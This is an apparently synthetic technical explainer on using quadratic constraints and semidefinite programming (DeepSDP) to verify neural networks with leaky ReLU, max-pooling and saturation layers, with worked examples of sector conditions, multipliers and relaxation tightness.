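# Quadratic constraints for leaky ReLU, max-pooling and saturation layers

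## How can quadratic inequalities stand in for a layer of a neural network?

A quadratic constraint (QC) is an inequality of degree two that every input-output pair of some operation satisfies. Engineers use QCs to prove that a system is safe or stable when part of it is too irregular to analyse directly. They replace the irregular part with the inequalities it obeys, then analyse the result. This suits neural networks because their irregular parts are simple functions repeated many times. The best known is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The method also applies to the leaky ReLU, which keeps a fraction of each negative number; to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of a group of numbers; and to saturation, which clips a number to a fixed interval, as happens when a motor receives a command beyond its limits.

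### The verification problem

A feed-forward network alternates between two steps. It multiplies a vector by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, then applies a fixed scalar function φ, the activation function, to each entry of the result. With a single hidden layer, the network is f(x) = W¹φ(W⁰x + b⁰) + b¹, where only φ is nonlinear.

Verifying a network f means determining whether it maps every point of an input set X into a set of safe outputs. For an image classifier, X might be the set of images that differ from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and the safe outputs are the score vectors in which the correct class scores highest. Testing individual inputs cannot prove that f is safe, since X is infinite. Exact methods such as mixed-integer programming can decide whether it is, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

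Suppose every input-output pair (x, φ(x)) of a layer φ satisfies a list of quadratic inequalities. We can then replace the layer with the list and allow any pair (x, y) that satisfies it. This replacement is called a relaxation. The allowed pairs include all the true ones and usually some others. If every allowed pair leads to a safe output, then so does every true pair, and the proof is sound. The converse fails because one of the extra pairs may lead to an unsafe output even when the network itself never does. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) explain in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* that the method never passes an unsafe network, but it raises false alarms at a rate that depends on how closely the larger set fits the true one. This looseness is called conservatism.

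### Constraints on input-output pairs

Fazlyab and colleagues write a QC with the vector z = (x, φ(x), 1) and a symmetric matrix Q. The function φ satisfies the QC if zᵀQz ≥ 0 for every x. For a single neuron with output y = φ(x), that expands to

q₁₁x² + 2q₁₂xy + q₂₂y² + 2q₁₃x + 2q₂₃y + q₃₃ ≥ 0.

The last three terms exist only because of the 1 at the end of z, which classical robust control usually leaves out. Without it, every term has degree two, so if a pair (x, y) satisfies the constraint, (−x, −y) does too. Any such constraint that holds for max(0, x) therefore also holds for min(0, x). Including the 1 makes linear inequalities special cases of the QC. For example, setting q₂₃ = ½ and every other entry to zero gives y ≥ 0. It also allows bounds on the output, such as 1 − y² ≥ 0.

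For the ReLU, three conditions are enough to pin down the graph completely:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y(y − x) = 0.

The equation leaves two candidates, y = 0 and y = x. At x = 3, the candidates are 0 and 3, and y ≥ x rules out 0. At x = −3, they are 0 and −3, and y ≥ 0 rules out −3. Researchers try to describe other layers with similarly short lists of constraints.

Many activation functions have no such exact description by a few quadratics, so we describe them by broader properties instead. The oldest of these is the sector condition. A function lies in the sector [α, β] if (y − αx)(y − βx) ≤ 0 at every point of its graph, which means that the graph stays inside the double wedge between the lines y = αx and y = βx. The ReLU lies in the sector [0, 1], and its graph runs along the edges of the wedge.

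A sector only compares each point with the origin, so a function can still have steep sections inside the wedge. Slope restriction prevents this. A function is slope-restricted in [α, β] if every chord of its graph has a slope between α and β. The graph then stays inside the wedge wherever on the graph the wedge's tip is placed. The hyperbolic tangent and the ReLU are both slope-restricted in [0, 1].

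An incremental quadratic constraint applies the same idea to the difference Δx between two inputs x and x̃ and the resulting difference Δy between the function's outputs, without using the individual points. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, define the constraint by (Δx, Δy)ᵀQ(Δx, Δy) ≥ 0 for every pair of inputs from the sets of interest. Slope restriction is the standard example, since it is equivalent to (Δy − αΔx)(Δy − βΔx) ≤ 0. If each pair of inputs is plotted as a dot at (Δx, Δy), all the dots lie in the wedge between the lines of slope α and β. For the ReLU, they fill the interior of the wedge as well as its edges. For example, the inputs −1 and 1 have outputs 0 and 1, which gives the dot (2, 1), halfway between the lines. Incremental constraints lose the information about where each neuron's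 input lies, but they can express bounds on sensitivity directly. For example, the incremental QC L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² ≥ 0 means that the function amplifies no change by more than a factor L, so L bounds its Lipschitz constant.

### Where the method came from

Sectors come from a problem in control engineering called absolute stability. A linear system receives feedback through a nonlinear element, such as a valve, and the engineer knows little about that element except that its graph lies in a given sector. *Stability-Preserving Model Reduction of Networked Lur'e Systems* (2024) defines the system as absolutely stable if, for every nonlinearity in the sector, its resting state is stable and all starting states return to rest. Scholl (2026), in *A Lyapunov-Based Perspective on Absolute Stability*, treats the sector as the set of points where a quadratic form is nonnegative, and looks for an energy-like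 function whose rate of change along the system's motion is at most the negative of that form, so the energy cannot grow wherever the nonlinearity stays in the sector.

Hashemi and colleagues trace the use of quadratic constraints from George Zames in 1966 through Vladimir Yakubovich to Alexandre Megretski and Anders Rantzer, whose 1997 paper on integral quadratic constraints (the same kind of inequality, summed over time) is a standard reference. In 2018, Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang brought the approach to neural networks by building a semidefinite relaxation for ReLU networks from the three conditions above. Fazlyab and colleagues then used the full range of constraints from control engineering, which extended the approach to other activation functions. Work on Lipschitz constants and on feedback loops with neural-network controllers followed within about a year.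 *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) still describes semidefinite relaxation as among the tightest available.

### The S-procedure

The S-procedure is a way to find weights that prove one quadratic inequality follows from a list of others.

Take two numbers a and b that satisfy b(a − b) ≥ 0, which is the sector [0, 1] with a as input and b as output. Does it follow that a² − b² ≥ 0, in other words that b is never larger than a in magnitude? One way to prove it is to write the target as a nonnegative multiple τ of the known inequality plus something that cannot be negative. With τ = 2 this works:

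a² − b² = 2·b(a − b) + (a − b)².

The weight τ is called a multiplier. A computer can search for it without clever algebra, because the leftover a² − b² − τb(a − b) is a quadratic form, which is never negative exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite. The matrix has rows (1, −τ/2) and (−τ/2, τ − 1). Its determinant is −(τ − 2)²/4, so τ = 2 is the only multiplier that works.

In general, each known inequality has the form zᵀPᵢz ≥ 0, and the target has the form zᵀP₀z ≥ 0. The target follows if there are nonnegative multipliers τᵢ that make P₀ − Στᵢ Pᵢ positive semidefinite. If a known constraint is an equation, its multiplier may have either sign. The unknowns enter this condition linearly, so it is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Finding the best multipliers is then a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem that standard software solves reliably at moderate size.

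According to Scholl, if the S-procedure has one known inequality and some point satisfies it strictly, a suitable multiplier exists if and only if the implication is true. With several inequalities, suitable multipliers still prove the implication, but they may not exist even when it is true. This is usually the case that applies to a network, which has at least one inequality per neuron.

### The matrix inequality for one hidden layer

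DeepSDP, the program of Fazlyab and colleagues, applies this recipe to a network. For one hidden layer, collect the input x, the hidden layer's output x¹ = φ(W⁰x + b⁰) and the constant 1 into a single vector. The condition is

M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix on the left is negative semidefinite. Each term is a quadratic inequality rewritten in terms of that common vector:

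- M_in(P) holds the input set. P ranges over matrices with (x, 1)ᵀP(x, 1) ≥ 0 for all x in X. For a box these come from the products (xᵢ − lower limit)(upper limit − xᵢ) ≥ 0, each with a nonnegative multiplier.
- M_mid(Q) holds the activation layer, together with the weights W⁰ and biases b⁰. Q is any weighted combination of valid QCs for φ.
- M_out(S) holds the safety requirement and the last weights W¹ and b¹. The user fixes S so that safety means (x, f(x), 1)ᵀS(x, f(x), 1) ≤ 0.

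The solver chooses the multipliers in P and Q. To prove safety, we multiply the matrix inequality on both sides by the common vector of any true input and its hidden-layer output. The first two terms are nonnegative because the constraints are valid, and the total is at most zero, so the third term must be at most zero, which is the safety requirement. For deeper networks, the vector includes every layer's output, and the argument is otherwise the same. If S contains an unknown bound d, as in cᵀf(x) ≤ d, the solver can minimise d instead of only checking a given value.

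The smallest possible case fits on a page. Let the network be one ReLU, y = max(0, x), with x between −1 and 1, and let the claim be y ≤ 1. In the vector (x, y, 1) the input constraint is 1 − x² ≥ 0, the layer contributes 2y(x − y) ≥ 0, and the safety term is 2(y − 1). All the multipliers are already in place, and the sum is

(1 − x²) + 2y(x − y) + 2(y − 1) = −(x − y)² − (1 − y)²,

which is never positive. The matrix has rows (−1, 1, 0), (1, −2, 1) and (0, 1, −1), and it proves the claim with nothing to spare, since y does reach 1.

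Stretch the interval to −1 ≤ x ≤ 3 and ask for the largest value of y − ¾x, and the looseness appears. The true answer is 0.75, attained at both ends. The input constraint (x + 1)(3 − x) ≥ 0 and the three ReLU conditions give 0.875, through the identity

0.875 − (y − ¾x) = ⅛(x + 1)(3 − x) + ½y(x − y) + ½(1 + x/2 − y)².

No other choice of multipliers gives a better bound. Let x be random with mean ½ and mean square 4, and set y = 1 + x/2. Most of these pairs (x, y) violate at least one constraint, but every constraint holds on average. A proof by multipliers uses only a weighted sum of the constraints, so any bound it gives must also hold for the average of y − ¾x over these pairs, which is 0.875.

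A different list closes the gap. In a 2021 tutorial, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, in *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming*, describe the ReLU on an interval by three sectors. Let L be the height of the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph, here L = ¾(x + 1). Their conditions are y(y − x) = 0, y(y − L) ≤ 0 and (y − x)(y − L) ≤ 0. Now

L − y = ⅓y(L − y) + (y − x)(L − y) + (4/3)(L − y)²,

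where nothing on the right can be negative. So y ≤ L, and the bound on y − ¾x drops to exactly 0.75. Both lists describe the same graph on the same interval, down to the last point, yet they yield different bounds. An exact description of a layer is therefore no guarantee of an exact answer. What counts is which inequalities the solver has to combine, and much of the work on other layers consists of finding extra ones that are redundant as descriptions but useful in the sum.

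Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, name two main causes of conservatism for ReLU networks: constraints that treat each neuron as independent of the others, and loose pre-activation bounds, the lower and upper limits on the number that enters each neuron. Both get worse with depth. Fazlyab and colleagues compared DeepSDP with an exact solver on random ReLU networks with ten inputs, averaging the results over 100 networks at each depth. With one hidden layer, the exact maximum was 1.07, DeepSDP's bound was 1.12, and the bound from a linear-programming relaxation was 1.81. With two layers, the figures were 2.04, 2.52 and 7.62. They report no exact values for deeper networks, so the error of the bounds there is unknown.

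### Functions made of straight pieces

The ReLU is convenient because its graph consists of two straight pieces, each with its own linear equation. The operations below are also piecewise linear. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) notes, for the ReLU and saturation, that such functions can be described exactly by polynomial equations and inequalities.

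| Operation | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | y = x if x ≥ 0, y = αx if x < 0, with 0 < α < 1 | α = 0.1, x = −2 gives y = −0.2 |
| Max-pooling | y = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | (0.3, −1, 2, 0.5) gives y = 2 |
| Saturation | sat(v) = v clipped to [−1, 1] | sat(1.7) = 1 |
| Dead-zone | dz(v) = v − sat(v) | dz(1.7) = 0.7 |

The dead-zone is the part of v that saturation cuts off. It is zero while v stays within the limits and equals the excess when v goes beyond them. Many control papers define it with the opposite sign, which flips some inequalities and often causes confusion when comparing results.

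The output of max-pooling depends on several inputs at once, whereas the other three layers act on one number at a time and so can each be drawn as a wedge in the plane.

Max-pooling and saturation can instead be rewritten with ordinary ReLUs. The maximum of two numbers a and b is a + max(0, b − a), and sat(v) = −1 + max(0, v + 1) − max(0, v − 1). Fazlyab and colleagues did this for a controller whose output had to stay within limits, expressing the clipping as two additional ReLU layers. The rewriting is exact, but every additional neuron adds a row and a column to the matrix inequality, along with more constraints for the solver to combine. The leaky ReLU doesn't need to be rewritten because it differs from the ReLU only in the slope of one piece.

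## How is a single leaky ReLU described by the sector [α, 1]?

An ordinary ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so gradient-based training cannot adjust a neuron whose input stays negative. The leaky ReLU avoids this with its small slope α. Its two straight pieces also mean that the ratio y/x can only be α or 1 when x is not zero. Both numbers lie in the interval [α, 1], so (y/x − α)(y/x − 1) ≤ 0, and multiplying by x² gives

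(y − αx)(y − x) ≤ 0.

This is the sector [α, 1]. The condition also holds at x = 0, where y = 0. Because y/x takes only the values α and 1, one of the factors is always zero, and so is the product. The graph lies entirely on the boundary of the sector. Fazlyab and colleagues note that smooth activations are harder to describe because they do not lie on the boundary of any sector.

### From the sector to the exact graph

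Take α = 0.1. At x = 2 the sector allows every y from 0.2 to 2, although the true output is 2. At x = −2 it allows every y from −2 to −0.2, although the true output is −0.2. Three conditions remove all the false points:

(y − αx)(y − x) = 0, y ≥ x, y ≥ αx.

The equation removes the interior of the wedge, such as the point (2, 1), and leaves the lines y = αx and y = x, which cross at the origin. The inequality y ≥ x then removes the half of y = αx to the right of the origin, which contains points such as (2, 0.2). The inequality y ≥ αx removes the half of y = x to the left of the origin, which contains points such as (−2, −2). The remaining points form the graph of max(αx, x), which is the leaky ReLU.

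Replacing the equation with the sector inequality (y − x)(y − αx) ≤ 0 would not change this set. The constraints y ≥ x and y ≥ αx already imply that the product is at least zero, so with the sector inequality it must equal zero. A proof by multipliers cannot multiply two constraints together, however, so it can use the inequality (y − x)(y − αx) ≥ 0 only if that is included as a separate constraint.

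### The matrix and its multipliers

Fazlyab and colleagues combine the three conditions for the general function max(αx, βx) in their Lemma 3. For a single leaky ReLU, β is 1 and the terms that link several neurons drop out. In the vector (x, y, 1) the matrix is:

| | x | y | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | −2αλ | (1 + α)λ | −ν − αη |
| **y** | (1 + α)λ | −2λ | ν + η |
| **1** | −ν − αη | ν + η | 0 |

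The multiplier λ belongs to the equation and may have either sign. The multipliers ν and η belong to y ≥ x and y ≥ αx and must be nonnegative. To check the matrix, multiply it out. Each entry off the diagonal counts twice, which gives

−2αλx² + 2(1 + α)λxy − 2λy² − 2(ν + αη)x + 2(ν + η)y.

The first three terms are −2λ times y² − (1 + α)xy + αx², which factors into (y − αx)(y − x). The rest splits by multiplier, and the total is

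−2λ(y − αx)(y − x) + 2ν(y − x) + 2η(y − αx).

On the graph, the first term is zero and the other two are nonnegative, so the quadratic constraint holds for every allowed choice of multipliers.

The check is worth doing because the preprints contain two slips. In one version of the preprint, the proof of Lemma 3 has 0 in the top-left entry, while the lemma itself and the proof in another version have −2αβλ. The zero is correct only when one of the two slopes is zero, as for the plain ReLU. For α = 0.1 and a positive λ, it widens the sector from [0.1, 1] to [0, 1.1], which is valid but loose. For a negative λ, the constraint is wrong. At the true point (−2, −0.2) with λ = −1 and ν = η = 0, the expression equals −0.8, so the constraint would exclude a real input-output pair, and a verifier built on it could certify an unsafe network as safe.

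The second error is in Lemma 4, which covers bounded inputs. Both preprint versions give the y-block as −2T, but T holds only the terms that link neurons. The block is therefore missing the −2λ from each neuron's own equation, although the lemma's proof starts from a sum that includes it. For a single neuron, this makes the diagonal entry for y zero. A negative semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal must have zeros along that whole row, and no nonnegative ν and η can achieve this when the claim is an upper bound on y. The solver would find no proof, which makes the mistake easy to notice.

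The diagonal entry also limits when a negative λ is useful. For one neuron and a linear safety requirement, nothing else contributes to the y² term, so −2λ must be at most zero and λ cannot be negative. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) restricts λ to nonnegative values, although its relaxation contains the full equation. This restriction is always sound, and it does not weaken the result for one neuron with a linear requirement. A negative λ can help when the claim is quadratic. For example, (y − αx)(y − x) ≥ 0 holds for every input-output pair of the leaky ReLU, but proving it requires a negative λ.

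### A leaky ReLU as a ReLU with a bypass

Let r = max(0, x) be the ordinary ReLU of the same input. Then

y = αx + (1 − α)r.

For x ≥ 0 the right side is αx + (1 − α)x = x, and for x < 0 it is αx. A leaky ReLU is therefore an ordinary ReLU scaled by 1 − α, plus a straight path that carries αx around it. Subtracting αx or x from both sides gives

y − αx = (1 − α)r and y − x = (1 − α)(r − x),

and multiplying these two equations gives (y − αx)(y − x) = (1 − α)²r(r − x). Since 1 − α is positive, each leaky ReLU condition holds exactly when the corresponding ReLU condition holds: the equation matches r(r − x) = 0, y ≥ αx matches r ≥ 0, and y ≥ x matches r ≥ x.

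Multiplying λ by (1 − α)² and ν and η by 1 − α turns any multipliers that prove a claim about y into multipliers that prove the same claim about αx + (1 − α)r. The semidefinite programs for the two forms have the same size and give the same bound. A tool written for ReLU networks can therefore handle leaky ReLUs if it accepts the extra linear path αx.

Another rewriting, y = max(0, x) − α·max(0, −x), needs no such path but uses two ReLUs per neuron. The second ReLU enlarges the matrix, and the program becomes looser unless it also includes the constraint that the two ReLU outputs differ by x.

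At a given x, the gap between the largest y that a relaxation allows and the true y is 1 − α times the gap for an ordinary ReLU on the same interval. With α = 0.1, the gap is 10% smaller.

### One neuron on the interval [−1, 2]

Let α = 0.1 and let x lie between −1 and 2. We compare the relaxations by the largest output each allows at x = 0, where the true output is 0.

The triangle relaxation is the smallest convex region that contains the graph over the interval. Its lower edges are the two pieces of the graph, and its upper edge is the line L = 0.7x + 0.6 from (−1, −0.1) to (2, 2). At x = 0, the region allows outputs from 0 to 0.6.

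For the semidefinite program, the interval enters as (x + 1)(2 − x) ≥ 0, or x² ≤ x + 2. Together with the three leaky ReLU conditions, it allows outputs up to 0.9·√2/2 ≈ 0.636, which is worse than the triangle. In terms of the ReLU output r, the best upper line that multipliers can prove at x = 0 comes from the identity

√2/2 + (1/2 + √2/8)x − r = (√2/8)(x + 1)(2 − x) + (√2/2)r(x − r) + (√2/2)(√2/2 + x/2 − r)².

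No term on the right can be negative, so r is at most about 0.707 + 0.677x, and y = 0.1x + 0.9r is at most about 0.636 + 0.709x. The triangle's upper line touches the graph at both ends of the interval, but this line passes slightly above it, by 0.027 at x = −1 and 0.055 at x = 2.

The loss comes from averaging. Taken literally, the sector inequality at x = 0 reads y² ≤ 0 and allows only y = 0. But, as with the plain ReLU, a bound proved by multipliers must also cover pairs that satisfy the constraints only on average. Take two pairs with equal weight:

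- x = √2 with its true output, 1.414;
- x = −√2 with its true output, −0.141.

Their average is x = 0, y = 0.636. Both pairs lie on the graph of the leaky ReLU, so each satisfies the three activation conditions. However, −√2 lies outside the interval. The input constraint does not exclude it, because x² and x + 2 both average 2. The triangle's value of 0.6 also comes from averaging pairs on the graph, but it uses the two ends of the interval, x = −1 with weight two thirds and x = 2 with weight one third. The quadratic version of the interval restricts only the averages of x and x², so individual inputs can lie outside the interval. As a result, the quadratic constraints can give a looser bound than the triangle for a single neuron.

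How much this costs depends on how lopsided the interval is. For an interval from l to u with l < 0 < u, the same calculation gives an upper limit at x = 0 of (1 − α)√(−lu)/2, against (1 − α)(−lu)/(u − l) for the triangle. With α = 0.1:

| Interval for x | Triangle, largest y at x = 0 | SDP with the interval as a quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| [−1, 2] | 0.60 | 0.636 |
| [−1, 4] | 0.72 | 0.90 |
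| [−1, 9] | 0.81 | 1.35 |

On an interval symmetric about 0, the two inputs that the SDP averages are the endpoints, so the SDP and triangle relaxations give the same upper bound. On [−1, 9], the SDP bound at input 0 averages the outputs at −3 and 3. Because −3 lies outside the interval, this bound is two thirds higher than the triangle's.

The lower limit on y at x = 0 depends on the linear inequalities. If the program contains only the sector inequality and x² ≤ x + 2, it allows y = −0.636, the average of the points (√2, 0.141) and (−√2, −1.414). These points lie on the false half-lines that y ≥ x and y ≥ αx, respectively, exclude. Adding y ≥ αx makes the lower limit exactly 0 again, because any average of points that satisfy a linear inequality also satisfies it.

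Azuma and colleagues study when the averaging does not affect the result. They treat DeepSDP as the dual of a relaxation in which a positive semidefinite matrix stands for the unknown products x², xy and y². That relaxation is exact if and only if it has a rank-one solution, meaning that all the averages come from a single pair (x, y). The two-pair average above has rank two. They derive a condition that guarantees a rank-one solution for a network with one neuron, and show that a single layer with a box of inputs reduces to this case when its weight matrix is diagonal. Their analysis covers the standard ReLU. Extending it to a leaky ReLU would require carrying the extra term αx through the problem and checking the condition again.

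### Repairing the upper limit

The three sectors that closed the gap for the plain ReLU do the same here. In their 2021 tutorial, Fazlyab and colleagues prefer them because they need one constraint fewer than the list with a separate quadratic for the interval. Carried over to the leaky ReLU by the change of variable, they are

(y − αx)(y − x) = 0, (y − αx)(L − y) ≥ 0, (y − x)(L − y) ≥ 0,

where L is the upper edge of the triangle. With α = 0.1 and L = 0.7x + 0.6,

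0.9(L − y) = ½(y − 0.1x)(L − y) + (y − x)(L − y) + (3/2)(L − y)².

The right-hand side is nonnegative, so y ≤ L, and the upper bound on y at x = 0 falls from 0.636 to 0.6. Similar identities give y ≥ x and y ≥ αx from the same three sectors, so (x, y) stays in the triangle. The three sectors also imply the old constraint (x + 1)(2 − x) ≥ 0, so adding it back would not tighten the relaxation for this neuron.

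We can check that the new inequalities are valid on each piece of the graph separately. For x ≥ 0, the output is y = x, and (y − 0.1x)(L − y) becomes 0.27x(2 − x), which is nonnegative up to x = 2. For x < 0, the output is y = 0.1x, so the product is zero.

Khalife and colleagues automate this kind of search for any scalar relation on a bounded interval. Their method uses a small convex program to fit candidate quadratics to sample points on and off the graph. It then proves that each candidate is nonnegative on every piece of the graph by writing it as a combination of sums of squares. This proof is needed because a quadratic that is nonnegative at all the sample points may still be negative between them.

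The triangle relaxation does as well as the quadratic constraints for one neuron, but the quadratic constraints can give a tighter bound for two. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ of two leaky ReLUs, again with α = 0.1, satisfy x₁² + x₂² ≤ 4. Each input can range over [−2, 2], so each triangle allows an output of 0.9 at zero, and the sum y₁ + y₂ can reach 1.8 there. In the SDP, a neuron whose input averages zero has an output of at most 0.45 times the root mean square of that input. The two mean squares total at most 4, so the sum is at most 0.9√2 ≈ 1.27. No convex relaxation can give a lower bound, because the inputs (√2, √2) and (−√2, −√2) both lie in the disc, average to zero, and have true output sums that average 1.27. The SDP bound is tighter because the SDP includes x² as a variable and can combine it with a quadratic limit on several inputs, while the triangles use only one range per neuron.

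### Neurons whose sign is known

Pre-activation bounds often determine which piece of the graph a neuron uses. If the lower bound on x is at least 0, the neuron is active, y equals x, and the sector [α, 1] narrows to [1, 1]. If the upper bound is below 0, the neuron is inactive, y equals αx, and the sector is [α, α]. Fazlyab and colleagues find these cases with a preliminary pass that takes little compute, for example interval bound propagation, which calculates lower and upper limits for each value in the network, one layer at a time. When l ≤ 0 ≤ u, a leaky ReLU maps the input interval [l, u] to [αl, u], so [−1, 2] becomes [−0.1, 2] when α = 0.1. The next weight matrix then combines these intervals into limits for the next layer.

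When the sign of x is known, the leaky ReLU is linear, but this helps a solver only if the constraints include it. For example, if x lies between 1 and 2, the output equals x. A program that still uses the sector [0.1, 1], the two linear inequalities and (x − 1)(2 − x) ≥ 0 allows an output of 1.537 at x = 1.5.

Narrowing the sector to [1, 1] gives (y − x)² ≤ 0, which is equivalent to y = x but awkward for the solver. Proving y ≤ x + ε from it requires a multiplier of at least 1/(4ε), so the bound approaches x only as the multiplier grows without limit. Fazlyab and colleagues avoid this by letting ν take either sign for an active neuron, because y ≥ x has become the equation y = x. The bound y ≤ x then follows with a finite multiplier. For an inactive neuron, η may take either sign because y ≥ αx has become y = αx.

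In another version, from the 2021 tutorial, Fazlyab and colleagues describe an active ReLU on [l, u] by the equations (y − x)(x − l) = 0 and (y − x)(x − u) = 0, along with the interval constraint. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (u − l)(y − x) = 0, so together they imply y = x when l < u. They also relate xy to x², which the linear equation alone does not do inside an SDP. An active leaky ReLU satisfies the same equations, and an inactive one satisfies them with y − αx in place of y − x.

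One can also substitute the known formula for y and remove the neuron from the matrix. An inactive ReLU then disappears because its output is zero, but an inactive leaky ReLU still passes αx to the next layer, so its contribution has to be included in the weights that follow.

When a neuron's input can have either sign, tighter input bounds help more gradually. If the input interval shrinks from [−1, 2] to [−0.5, 2], the triangle relaxation's upper bound on the output at x = 0 falls from 0.6 to 0.36. The SDP's upper bound, with the interval included as a quadratic constraint, falls from 0.636 to 0.45.

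### Slopes above 1

Some networks learn α during training, and it can fall outside the range 0 to 1 unless the designer restricts it. The formulas above can be adapted to most values of α.

Take α = 2. The usual definition gives y = 2x for negative x and y = x otherwise, so −1 goes to −2 and 1 goes to 1. In both cases the output is the smaller of 2x and x. The maximum has become a minimum, and the exact description is

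(y − αx)(y − x) = 0, y ≤ x, y ≤ αx.

When α > 1, the sector is [1, α] and the product is unchanged. The only change in the matrix is that ν and η must be at most zero instead of at least zero. The signs reverse because the change of variable still holds but 1 − α is now negative, so y − αx = (1 − α)r is at most zero.

Fazlyab and colleagues define the leaky ReLU piece by piece in one preprint version and as max(ax, x) in another, where a is their symbol for the slope α. The two definitions agree when a ≤ 1 and differ when a > 1. For a = 2 and an input of 1, the first gives 1 and the second gives 2. Their statement that the function lies in the sector between 1 and a is true of both definitions, but the linear inequalities for one do not always hold for the other. For a = 2, a verifier that applies y ≥ x and y ≥ 2x to the piecewise function excludes every true pair except (0, 0), and its guarantees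 would then concern a different network.

Rescaling avoids treating α > 1 as a separate case. When α > 1, the piecewise function equals −α times an ordinary leaky ReLU with slope 1/α, applied to −x. For example, with α = 2 and x = −1, the inner function maps 1 to 1, and multiplying by −2 gives −2, which equals αx. The weights before and after the neuron can absorb the factors −1 and −α. At α = 1, the function is the straight line y = x, and the neuron needs no relaxation.

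### Slopes below 0

The exact conditions still hold when α is negative. For negative x, αx is positive and so larger than x, which means the function is still max(αx, x). The signs in the matrix also stay the same. With α = −1, the function is the absolute value. The relaxation gap grows because the factor 1 − α is now greater than 1. On the interval [−1, 2] with α = −0.5, the triangle allows outputs up to 1.0 at x = 0, and the SDP with the interval written as a quadratic constraint allows outputs up to 1.061.

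A leaky ReLU with negative α is not monotone. With α = −0.5, an increase in x from −2 to −1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.5. Fazlyab and colleagues state the sector and slope properties only for positive a. They derive them from the fact that the usual activations are gradients of convex functions, which a function that falls and then rises cannot be. The slope restriction [α, 1] still holds because the graph has only the slopes α and 1, so the slope of any chord is a weighted average of the two. But the Lipschitz constant is the larger of 1 and |α|, so a neuron with α = −3 can triple a change in its input even though the upper end of its sector is 1.

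Interval bound propagation also has to change when α is negative. For an increasing function, the smallest and largest outputs on an input interval [l, u] are the outputs at l and u. With α = −0.5 on [−4, 1], that rule gives a lower limit of 2 and an upper limit of 1, but the true range is [0, 2], with the minimum at x = 0. For negative α, the lower limit should be 0 whenever the interval contains 0, and the upper limit should be the larger of αl and u.

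If each neuron learns its own α, the sector matrix still applies to each neuron separately, but constraints that link several neurons apply only if those neurons all compute the same function.

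## How do constraints on a whole leaky ReLU layer tighten the bounds?

Applying the single-neuron conditions to every neuron already describes a whole layer exactly, but inequalities that relate different neurons can still tighten the bounds.

### Comparing two neurons by slope

Let two neurons have inputs xᵢ and xⱼ and outputs yᵢ and yⱼ. Both compute the same function φ, so the points (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xⱼ, yⱼ) lie on the same graph. The chord between them has a slope from α to 1, which gives

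(yᵢ − yⱼ − α(xᵢ − xⱼ))(yᵢ − yⱼ − (xᵢ − xⱼ)) ≤ 0.

Fazlyab and colleagues give each pair a nonnegative multiplier λᵢⱼ and collect the multipliers in one matrix,

T = Σ λᵢⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over all pairs and eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Since (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀx = xᵢ − xⱼ, the number xᵀTx is the weighted sum of the squared differences (xᵢ − xⱼ)². Multiplying each pair's inequality by −2λᵢⱼ and adding them up gives

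−2αxᵀTx + 2(1 + α)xᵀTy − 2yᵀTy ≥ 0.

For two neurons, T has rows (λ, −λ) and (−λ, λ). Adding T to the diagonal matrix of single-neuron multipliers λᵢ does not change the size of the matrix for the whole layer.

Take f(x) = φ(x + 1) − φ(x), where x may be any real number. The two inputs always differ by 1, so f(x) lies between α and 1. Writing d for f(x), the pair inequality is (d − α)(1 − d) ≥ 0, and the upper bound follows from

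(1 − α)(1 − d) = (d − α)(1 − d) + (1 − d)².

Without the pair inequality, the single-neuron constraints give no finite bound. Suppose x averages 0 and has mean square m². With α = 0.1, those constraints allow the second neuron's output to average 0 while the first neuron's output averages more than 0.45m, and m can be arbitrarily large.

If every layer uses the same activation function, the constraints can also pair neurons in different layers, which Fazlyab and colleagues expect to help most in deep networks. Pre-activation bounds also allow more freedom in choosing λᵢⱼ. If they guarantee that two neurons are both active, the chord between them has slope 1, and if both are inactive, it has slope α. In either case the inequality becomes an equation, so λᵢⱼ may take either sign.

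### Multiplying conditions from different neurons

Let pᵢ = yᵢ − αxᵢ and qᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ. The conditions on one leaky ReLU become pᵢ ≥ 0, qᵢ ≥ 0 and pᵢqᵢ = 0. A positive input makes pᵢ positive and qᵢ zero, and a negative input does the reverse. The product of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative, so for any two neurons

pᵢpⱼ ≥ 0, qᵢqⱼ ≥ 0, qᵢpⱼ ≥ 0 and pᵢqⱼ ≥ 0.

The third of these is (yᵢ − xᵢ)(yⱼ − αxⱼ) ≥ 0. All four follow from the single-neuron conditions, but the program must still include them as separate constraints. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the ReLU version, in which p is the output and q is the output minus the input. The networks feed their own outputs back in over time, and the paper also applies the products to neurons at different time steps.

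The products make the slope inequality unnecessary. In terms of p and q its left-hand side is (pᵢ − pⱼ)(qᵢ − qⱼ), and because pᵢqᵢ and pⱼqⱼ are zero,

−(pᵢ − pⱼ)(qᵢ − qⱼ) = pᵢqⱼ + pⱼqᵢ.

The slope inequality is the sum of two products, so a program that contains the products can weight them separately. This requires four constraints per pair of neurons instead of one, or 19,800 instead of 4,950 for a layer of 100 neurons.

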